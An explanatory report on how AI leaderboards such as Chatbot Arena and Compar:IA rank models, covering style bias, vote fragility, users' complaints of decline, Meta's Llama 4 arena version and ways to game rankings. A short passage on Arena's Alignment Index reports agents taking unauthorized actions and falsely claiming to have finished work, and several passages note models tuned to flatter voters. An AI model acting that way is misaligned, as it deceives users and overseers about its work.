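Some of the Compar:IA results fit this explanation. One standard deviation of extra length was linked to 45 percent higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6 percent higher odds among longer ones. This pattern would make sense if people wanted enough detail and cared less about extra text once they had it. If they simply liked long answers, they would probably have kept rewarding extra length.

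Models that used more formatting tended to score higher (correlation 0.60). Good models may format their answers well, or formatting may attract votes. The scores can't show which explanation is right, because they come from those same votes.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore tested whether the adjusted rankings agreed better with outside benchmarks, and found that they didn't. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, for example from 0.717 to 0.703 with the Epoch index, though none of these changes was clearly larger than chance would produce. The full adjustment lowered the correlation with six of the benchmarks and raised it only with Aider Polyglot.

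This test can't rule out that style control helps in particular cases. The researchers couldn't match GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, two of the models that moved most on the live site, to an entry in the Epoch index. Style control also left Gemini 2.5 Flash 15 places above Gemini 3.1 Pro. The evidence gives no good reason to treat either ranking as the true order of capability.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing voters the same text with and without formatting. Until someone runs one, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side, which would at least show readers how much a model's rank depends on presentation.

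### How few votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing two votes from an older set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, or about 0.003 percent, changed the model in first place. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

The two leading models were both versions of GPT-4, released a few months apart. The version in second place had lost one vote to Vicuna-13B, which ranked 43rd, and another to a model that ranked 45th. Removing those two votes moved it into first place.

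Upsets like these have a large effect because, when the Bradley-Terry model fits scores, each vote pulls on a score in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. If an AI model with a predicted 85 percent chance of winning loses, the downward pull is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for a loss in an even match.

The result mostly shows that the top two models were almost tied. The researchers searched for the most damaging votes to remove, so losing any other two votes wouldn't necessarily change the leader. Removing 17 of 109,892 games was also enough to change the leader in a Bradley-Terry ranking of NBA basketball teams.

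The ranking from MT-bench, which used 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7 percent, to change the top-ranked model. The expert judges and better questions may explain this, but MT-bench also covered only six models, so closely matched models were less likely.

Deliberate interference is a more practical concern. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings. The person planting the votes has to know which answer comes from the model they want to promote, but other researchers have shown that the text alone is often enough to identify it.

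### When the two models are closely related

People often want to know whether a new version of a model is better than the old one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that Chatbot Arena's scores understate such differences. Excluding ties, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of 7,797 votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other models implied that it would win 60.3 percent. The direct votes imply a gap of about 105 points instead of 73.

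The researchers analyzed 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of winning (the logarithm of the odds) are proportional to the gap in scores. For each type of relationship, the researchers estimated a multiplier for these log-odds. A multiplier of 1 means the formula's predictions are right.

| Relationship between the models | Multiplier | Where the formula predicts 70%, the actual share is about |
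|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 76% |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 74% |
| Same company, different generation | 1.12 | 72% |

One plausible reason is that closely related models give similar answers, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. When the models are unrelated, one voter may prefer the tone of one answer while another prefers the layout of the other, and these differences in taste push the result toward 50 percent. Pairs with more similar wording produced more one-sided votes, but also more ties. Voters called a tie in 44 percent of comparisons between versions of one model and 35 percent of those between unrelated models.

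The effect was weaker in a smaller set of votes from 2025, but in the same direction. It matters little for the overall leaderboard, because about 89 percent of votes are between unrelated models, and correcting for it moved no model by more than three places. Someone deciding whether to switch to a new version would still do better to look at direct votes between the two versions. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 such votes were enough to estimate the share of wins to within three percentage points.

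The top three models in November 2026 were all versions of Gemini 4. Carbon was 15 points above Neon, which implies that it would win 52 percent of their matchups. Even with the largest multiplier in the table, it would win only about 53 percent.

### Who votes, and what they ask

Anyone can vote on either site, but the people who choose to may differ from most chatbot users. Chiang and colleagues expected Chatbot Arena's visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. In their data, 77 percent of conversations were in English and 5 percent were in Chinese. Compar:IA's data include neither voters' demographics nor a way to tell whether two votes came from the same person.

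Neither research team compared the voters with a representative sample of the public, so it is hard to say how a typical user's ranking would differ. The mix of questions matters too, and it still leans toward software. As of November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) placed about a third of Chatbot Arena's votes in its software and IT category.

The choice of questions can make the same two models look almost equal or far apart. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97 percent of the comparisons on programming games in Python but 53 percent of those on movie recommendations. Those results correspond to gaps of about 590 and 23 Arena points. GPT-4 Turbo may have favored a model from its own family, but that wouldn't explain why the result varied so much by topic.

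In November 2025, Arena introduced a leaderboard based only on expert-level prompts, which made up 5.5 percent of all prompts. It reported that this leaderboard separated the models more sharply.

Unlike a fixed benchmark, Arena also keeps getting new questions from the public. It says that about 70 percent of prompts each month are new, so a developer can't train a model on those exact questions in advance, but can still learn what kind of answer voters like.

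### From preferred answers to completed tasks

A blind vote on two short answers is a poor test of a model that works for an hour to produce a finished program. Arena now invites visitors on its front page to build dashboards, games and online shops, and in 2026 it began to measure what happens during longer tasks like these.

In June, it opened Agent Arena, a leaderboard for agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks in many steps. Its scores are based on what users do as well as what they prefer. They take into account whether users download the files an agent produces, ask it to try again or express disapproval, and how well the agent follows corrections.

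These signals reflect usefulness more directly than a preference between two answers does, but they still depend on what the user notices. For example, someone who downloads a spreadsheet presumably wants it, but may take a week to find a wrong formula that a controlled evaluation would have checked.

Arena changed two of the scores in the fall of 2026 so that they reward models for avoiding mistakes. The score for following corrections had counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and one that made no mistakes earned none. The score for command-line work had measured how quickly a model recovered from a failed command, and it ignored sessions with no failures. An AI judge now decides which commands really failed.

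In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures how often agents take unauthorized actions, make false attributions or claim to have finished work that they haven't. Preference votes could easily miss these false claims of finished work, since a person who sees only a confident final message has no reason to vote against it.

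## Complaints that a model has become worse

Users of almost every popular chatbot have at some point complained that it "got dumber". They say it has become lazy, refuses more requests or gives duller answers. The company may have changed the model or the software around it, or users may have come to expect more from an unchanged model. Either could lead to the same complaints, so the complaints alone can't show which happened.

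### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

By the summer of 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse since its release in March. OpenAI denied having degraded it, but a new study seemed to prove the enthusiasts right. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 had correctly identified 97.6 percent of the study's 500 prime numbers in March and only 2.4 percent in June.

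All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 percent. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study, added a test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost all of these prime too, while the June version called almost every number composite. The model's usual answer had changed, but neither version could really tell whether a number was prime.

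The revised version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used equal numbers of primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84 to 51 percent. The March version of GPT-4 probably did better here than in the reply's test because most composites picked at random have a small factor, such as 2 or 5, that is easy to spot. The reply used only composites with no factor below 30.

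The June version had also stopped following the instruction to think step by step. Its answers averaged about 4 characters, compared with 638 in March. Without that instruction, the two versions' scores were much closer, at 60 percent for March and 51 percent for June.

On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests exactly as written fell from 52 percent for the March version to 10 percent for the June version, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Without these marks, the June version solved 70 percent of the problems and the March version 52 percent. A programmer who pasted the answers straight into other software would have found the June version much worse, although it was better at writing code.

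The reply distinguishes capability from behavior. A model may still be able to do something but no longer do it in response to a familiar prompt. This distinction doesn't help users whose prompts have stopped working. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, the software developer Willison (2023) favored another explanation, that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. Testing that explanation requires people to keep judging a model that doesn't change.

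### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found such models in Chatbot Arena's blind votes. They used only frozen models, which don't change after release. Some were dated versions that companies promise not to change, such as gpt-4-0613, and others were open models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, from May 2023 to August 2024.

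"Both are bad" votes made up 17.1 percent of the total, and their share for a given pair of models rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Most pairs were on the site for only a few months, so the researchers also looked at the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all 14, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

Voters' choices between the two answers were much more stable. When they picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, with no trend up or down. Given the margin of error, that share could have changed by at most about 2 points over those seven months, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen by up to 9 points during 2023, when the site had few votes on a small set of early models, so the evidence for stable rankings covers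 only 2024.

People can become harsher judges without changing which answer they prefer. Suppose a voter rates one answer 6 out of 10 and the other 4, and accepts anything above 5. The voter picks the first answer. If their standard rises to 7, they will vote "both are bad", even though they still think the first answer is better. "Both are bad" is an absolute judgment that depends on the voter's standard, whereas choosing the better answer only requires comparing the two.

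The models on the site improved a lot over the same period. A typical model from August 2024 has an expected win share of about 78 percent against a typical one from May 2023. Yet people rejected both answers about as often as before. Across all votes, including those on models that weren't frozen, the share of "both are bad" was 19.4 percent at the start and 20.6 percent at the end.

### Ruling out other explanations

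Even if a model stays the same, people might ask it harder questions, or the site might change how it presents answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore repeated their analysis in 28 ways, many designed to rule out one such explanation. They estimated a rise every time. They also followed individual voters and compared newcomers who arrived at different times.

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" per month |
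|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 points |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, topic and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Only within periods when the site's page didn't change | 1.03 |
| The same voters over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

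Answer length matters because a company can give a frozen model new hidden instructions or a lower output limit, and either would probably change how long its answers are. The rise was smaller for models that passed the answer-length check, so such changes may explain some of the overall rise.

Harder prompts are the most difficult explanation to rule out, because the data include only labels for each prompt, such as "complex" or "creative", and not its text. By one standard calculation, unmeasured differences between prompts would have to be 36 times as strong as the measured ones to account for the whole rise. That figure could fall to 2.7 if prompts can explain more of people's votes than the calculation assumes. Harder prompts seem unlikely to explain the whole rise, but they could explain part of it.

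The same voters became harsher over time, so a changing mix of voters can't be the whole explanation either. Newcomers were also harsher on their first vote than earlier newcomers had been, which suggests that they formed their standards elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make people harsher in the next, so if better AI raised their standards, it did so gradually.

The study also shows how to correct for the drift. Of 18 frozen models with many votes, 17 appeared to get significantly worse, and "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month across the 18. From each model's results, the researchers subtracted the change in verdicts on pairs that didn't include that model, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Most of the apparent decline was therefore common to all the models, as it would be if the voters had changed.

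### How far the result reaches

The direction of the change is well supported, but its size is less certain, with estimates ranging from about 1 to 2.6 points a month. "Both are bad" votes jumped in the final week of the data, when the site's traffic surged, and leaving out that week lowers the main estimate to 1.56.

The researchers identified voters by network address, which several people can share. One person can also appear under several addresses, so some apparent newcomers may have been returning visitors. Only 6 percent of addresses stayed in the data for a month or more, but they accounted for 29 percent of the votes.

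Nobody asked the voters what standard they were applying. In the example above, a voter who kept the same standard but noticed more flaws might lower the scores from 6 and 4 to 4 and 2, and would also vote "both are bad". The votes therefore don't show whether voters changed their standard or noticed more flaws. They also don't show that better AI caused either change, because the models improved at a nearly constant rate, and many other things that could have affected the voters changed steadily too.

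The votes also ended in August 2024 and came from people who chose to compare chatbots. The study doesn't show whether ordinary users became pickier at the same rate, or whether standards are still rising now that models are far more capable.

### Faults that users noticed before the company's tests did

In August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent, and this time they were right. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that Anthropic eventually found in the systems that run its models. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, on August 31, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another corrupted some models' output for several days. The third, a compiler error, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

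Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*, 2025). Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's incident log, dates the first fault from August 5 to September 4. In the log, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs. It denies ever lowering quality on purpose to cope with demand.

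A test can easily miss a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a model normally solves 90 percent of tasks, and a fault lowers this to 60 percent for one request in a hundred. The model's overall score falls by 0.3 percentage points, much less than the standard error of about 1.3 points on a 500-task test. But in a million requests, the same fault would cause about 3,000 extra failures, and some of the people affected would complain.

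### When the product changes around the model

A second case, in 2026, involved Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces two months of complaints to three changes in the product:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because long waits had made the tool seem frozen. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on April 7.
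- On March 26, it tried to save computation by deleting the model's earlier reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the tool keep deleting reasoning on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made its choices and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

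Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. Willison (2026) points out in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints had a real basis, even though the models themselves did not cause the problems. The faults didn't affect Anthropic's API, the connection through which programmers send requests directly to a model. Someone who had run a benchmark through the API would have found no decline and might have wrongly concluded that users were imagining it. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticizes the company for taking seven weeks to explain the problems, while users assumed that they were causing them.

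OpenAI's investigation of similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool, had a less clear result. In the forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, some users complained that the tool failed at small tasks, while others said it kept freezing, which is a different problem from poor answers. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that a team worked on the problem full-time for a week and found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

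People were also using Codex differently. More sessions ran so long that the tool had to summarize the conversation and continue from the summary, and OpenAI's tests confirmed that accuracy fell each time this happened. Users had also connected more outside tools. So some of them may really have been getting worse results from the same model because they were giving it more complicated work.

An investigation that finds no major fault may still have missed one. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a first-hand account by the developer johnzfitch, describes a fault in versions of Codex released from October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The developer reported the fault in January 2026. The account doesn't establish how many of the earlier complaints the fault explains.

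### How to tell whether the model or the judge has changed

The most direct way to check whether a model has become worse is to save some prompts and answers while it seems to be working well. When it seems worse, the user can run the same prompts again, several times each because answers vary by chance. Someone else can then mix the old and new answers and hide their dates. If the user prefers the old answers, the product has probably become worse at those tasks. If the old answers now seem as disappointing as the new ones, the user's standards have probably risen.

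This takes more than a few prompts. With 100 pairs, the old answers would have to win about 60 times to be two standard errors from an even split. For questions with a definite answer, counting correct answers is better because it doesn't depend on anyone's standard.

The test also has to reproduce the conditions that led to the complaints. A short prompt sent through the API would have missed all three problems with Claude Code. Even in the product, the memory bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. The routing fault of 2025 affected far more requests at some times than at others, so a test run on a single afternoon could have missed it.

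A site or company that collects many ratings can include a frozen model for reference. Suppose users reject 20 percent of a product's answers in January and 30 percent in June, while rejections of the frozen model rise from 15 to 23 percent. Stricter judging then probably explains 8 points of the product's 10-point increase, and the other 2 may reflect a real decline. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend asking people both which answer is better and whether each is acceptable, to separate changes in standards from changes in ranking. They add that fixed pairs of prompts and answers would be an even stricter reference, since people can ask a frozen model new questions.

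A model used as a reference for comparison has to stay the same, and keeping the same name doesn't guarantee this. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 model services from ten providers, and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible next tokens. These probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for much larger shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models and none in the 19 OpenAI services.

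Monitoring one model this way would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so outsiders could easily watch many services. But only 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach on one large marketplace return these probabilities. The method also can't show whether a change made the answers better or worse. Finding that out still requires a test with checked answers or a blind comparison.

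## Llama 4: a model tuned to win public votes

In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 with a Chatbot Arena score from a different version of the model. The version people could download ranked 30 places lower when the site tested it. Later that month, researchers reported that large companies had privately tested many versions of their models on the site before choosing which to release.

### Two versions of Maverick

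Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on April 5 as open models, which means anyone can download their weights. In the launch announcement, quoted by Willison, Meta praised Maverick's low cost and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". This score, commonly called an Elo score, was higher than GPT-4o's and slightly lower than that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

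Meta had disclosed that the score came from another version, but in a phrase easy to miss. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that testers soon found that the downloadable Maverick performed differently from the one on the site, even with the hidden instructions Meta recommended. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting the model up. He also denied that Meta had trained it on test sets, saying "we would never do that". Setup problems could explain some poor answers, but the two versions were also different models.

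On April 8, the site said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that the company should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site promised to update its policies and to test the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by April 12.

| Version of Maverick | Rank on Chatbot Arena, April 2025 |
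|---|---|
| Experimental chat version | 2nd |
| Experimental chat version, with style control | 5th |
| Downloadable version | 32nd |

The site also released more than 2,000 comparisons, including the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. One commenter quoted on the blog thezvi joked that the way to win votes was to start by praising the user. The site released the comparisons before the downloadable version had a ranking, so they didn't include both versions' answers to the same prompts.

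Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, lowered the experimental version by only three places, so those two factors don't explain most of its advantage. It may have given more helpful answers, or voters may have liked its friendly tone, which style control doesn't adjust for.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was leaving to start a company at the time, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His account goes further than Meta's explanation, reported in *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, that it had tuned the experimental version for "conversationality".

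### What benchmarks showed about the released version

Controlled tests suggest that the downloadable Maverick was a good model but not a leading one. It ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on the combined index in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. It scored 67 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but only 16 percent on Aider Polyglot, a code-editing test. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis initially gave it 49 points on its own index, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek's V3 at 53.

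Even these scores depended on how the models worded their answers. Artificial Analysis had been rejecting multiple-choice answers written as "The best answer is A". When it began accepting them, Maverick gained one point, and the smaller Scout rose from 36 to 43.

Maverick did much worse on long documents. In a Fiction.live test of questions about complicated stories, it got 28.1 percent right on stories of 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had advertised that Maverick could handle a million tokens. Few visitors to a voting site are likely to paste in a novel and check answers about it, so votes would rarely reveal this weakness.

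The model that people could download was clearly less capable than second place suggested, but it may have been more capable than 32nd place suggested. The Decoder points out that many scores were very close, and that older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The benchmarks tested only the downloadable version, so they don't show whether tuning for conversation made the experimental version more or less capable.

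### Choosing the best of many private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models. It found 27 private Meta models on the site in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 launch, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that read images. Google had ten private models on the main site between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. Companies could publish only the score of the version they released and keep the other results private.

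Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They began their study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer votes than its rivals.

Testing more versions of a model can raise the highest score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, about what 1,200 votes would produce. On average, the highest score will be about two standard errors, or 20 points, above the true value. The table gives the average overstatement for other cases.

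| Equally good versions tested | 1,200 votes each | 4,800 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

A 20-point lead barely affects how often voters choose a model, but it can be worth many places when the top models are close.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores didn't really differ. That is true, but a company that could discard the lower score would still gain 17 points by luck. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance alone.

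The two sides disagree more about how large the gain usually is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says in a summary that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, but its main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more versions should raise the best score further. LMArena says the result depends on how much the researchers assumed versions would vary, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The calculation used for the table gives about 14, so LMArena's figure is plausible if the versions are equally good.

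The overstatement also shrinks as new votes arrive. A model that gained 20 points by luck from its first 1,200 votes will keep about 10 of them once it has 2,400 votes, and about 2 once it has 12,000. If the site counted only votes cast after release, the lucky gain would disappear immediately.

Real versions differ, so picking the highest scorer partly means picking a better model. If true scores vary as much as the random errors, with a standard deviation of 10 points each, the top scorer of 27 versions will be about 28 points above average, and about half of that lead will come from its true score. LMArena argues that it is good to help companies find their best models. But if voters also reward praise, repeated testing can help a company find the version whose praise wins the most votes.

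Meta had tuned the experimental version of Maverick for conversation, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the model's 30-place fall. Singh and colleagues couldn't tell how much Meta had gained by choosing among its private versions, because they had no access to those versions' scores.

LMArena denied favoring large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January. It planned to state the rule on submissions more explicitly. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena would also label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. In the 27-version example, those votes would reduce the overstatement from 20 points to about 8. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit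 of perhaps three private versions at a time and permanent publication of every score.

Fixed benchmarks also overstate the winner's score, because they contain a limited number of tasks and some models do well on them by chance. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing a smaller set of tasks from a benchmark and ranking the models again. They measured how far each winner's score on the smaller set exceeded its score on the whole benchmark, then scaled the result to the benchmark's full size. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowered the two leaders' score from 79.2 to 78.3 percent, a drop larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

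### Learning from the site's own votes

A company also learns what visitors ask and which answers they prefer, and it can learn more when its models appear more often. Singh and colleagues found that a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 percent of a day's votes, while the highest share for Reka, a startup, was 3.3 percent. They estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the site's data. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve the site for visitors, and that large companies often have several of those models.

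LMArena also accused the researchers of undercounting open models, which it said made up 40.9 percent of the total, not 8.8 percent. The published paper gives 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and 29.7 percent for those with downloadable weights, or 38.6 percent together. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which models to count as open.

Old prompts are useful because some are repeated. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

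To test how much data from Chatbot Arena could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from the site. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o judged the answers. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional knowledge.

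| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The improvement from 23.5 to 49.9 percent corresponds to about 200 points on the site's scale. LMArena replied that an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts aren't representative of its live votes. Arena-Hard rankings closely match the site's rankings (a correlation of 98.6 percent), but the match might be weaker for a model trained specifically on the site's data, so the gain in real votes could be much smaller.

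The MMLU scores show that a model can do much better on Arena-like prompts without gaining factual knowledge. Its answers might still be better in ways that a multiple-choice test would miss, such as following instructions more closely or explaining things more clearly.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the site listed only 47 as retired. This can distort a ranking when visitors' questions change. For instance, a model that is good at programming gains nothing from a later rise in programming questions if it no longer appears. LMArena said it would mark retired models clearly.

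### Why companies keep tuning for rank

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) used game theory to study why developers spend money on tuning for a particular test. In their mathematical model, each developer has an AI model with a fixed capability and can pay to raise its score on one benchmark. The developer's reward depends only on rank. The researchers assume that tuning has diminishing returns, that a more capable model always scores higher for the same amount of tuning, and that catching up with a stronger model never gets easier at higher scores.

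They looked for a Nash equilibrium, where no developer could do better by changing only its own spending. They proved that in any such equilibrium, nobody spends anything on tuning and the models rank in order of capability. But no equilibrium exists if any developer can overtake the model just above it for less than the higher place is worth.

Suppose first place is worth $5 million more than second, and company B, in second place, can overtake company A by spending $1 million on tuning. B will spend the money, which gives A a reason to spend enough to regain first place, and B's $1 million is then wasted. If B stops spending, A no longer needs to spend either, and B can profit by starting again. The ranking at any moment may therefore depend on which company tuned its model last.

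The proof doesn't show that every leaderboard has this problem. The competition can stabilize where overtaking is expensive or moving up one place is worth little. The problem is most likely to occur where the models' scores are close and a company can advertise a higher place as a victory. The proof also assumes that companies know one another's capabilities and that scores contain no noise, neither of which is true on Chatbot Arena.

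They recommend an approach called tune-before-test, in which the organizer gives every model the same training for the benchmark before scoring it, so that further tuning brings little extra gain. They tested this with five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on questions about what a pronoun refers to. Without the shared training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the models' ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, changing it would have taken at least 384,668 more. That last figure is only a rough estimate because it comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data.

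Tune-before-test would be hard to use for public votes. The organizer would need to be able to train every company's model, and that training might teach all the models to flatter visitors.

### Extra copies, chosen prompts and strategic votes

A company can also improve its chances of ranking first by entering several nearly identical models. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 percent chance of coming first. If one company enters five copies, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36 percent. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that an extra copy of a competitive model helps its company when there are enough models and votes. In simulations based on Chatbot Arena's scores from January 2026, some models rose seven or more places with one extra copy.

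Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models in advance. No model can then finish with a higher score than one its company ranked above it. A company that submits two identical copies of a model has to choose its favorite before seeing the votes, so the second copy no longer gives it an extra chance at a high score. The method works less well if companies misreport their order, which they may do to protect a model that could win a separate category, such as best open model. Hays and colleagues add that companies gain no advantage from lucky votes in private testing if the site counts only votes cast after a model's release.

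Other ways to raise a model's rank don't require a company to submit its own model. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested several on a public set of about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 55 models, without interfering with the live site. Strategic voting, which includes voting against a model's rivals even when the model itself isn't in the comparison, raised models by up to 20 places. Another method was to add up to ten copies of an unrelated model that the chosen model beats unusually often, which raised the chosen model by up to 15 places.

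These methods work because the Bradley-Terry ranking behaves like the Borda count, an election system in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. Adding a weak candidate can therefore change the order of two strong ones if voters who prefer one of them also tend to rank the new candidate above the other.

Choosing prompts that suit a model was almost as effective, and it doesn't require dishonest votes. One Reka model moved from 33rd to 18th after the researchers added votes on Hungarian prompts, which it handled unusually well. Combining chosen prompts with extra copies raised one model by 45 places.

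The largest effects required adding up to 10,000 votes, a tenth of the original total. The number required grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so similar changes to the main leaderboard, which has 9.2 million votes, could take hundreds of thousands. Smaller leaderboards for code or search are more vulnerable. People would also need to recognize the anonymous models to vote strategically. The researchers identified open models with more than 80 percent precision, but did much worse with models available only through companies' own services.

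Fleisig and colleagues suggest verifying voters, limiting similar submissions and giving different groups of prompts equal weight. They also tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. With this formula, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places.

### A business that ranks its customers

A high rank is useful publicity, as Meta's announcement shows, and companies can overtake each other within days. Singh and colleagues note that a Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model regained the lead the next day. They think Google is unlikely to have returned to first place so quickly unless it was testing several versions at once.

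The company behind the site, now called Arena, has a financial interest in these contests. In September 2025, it launched a paid service that uses visitors' feedback to analyze models for developers and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, when annualized revenue was $30 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

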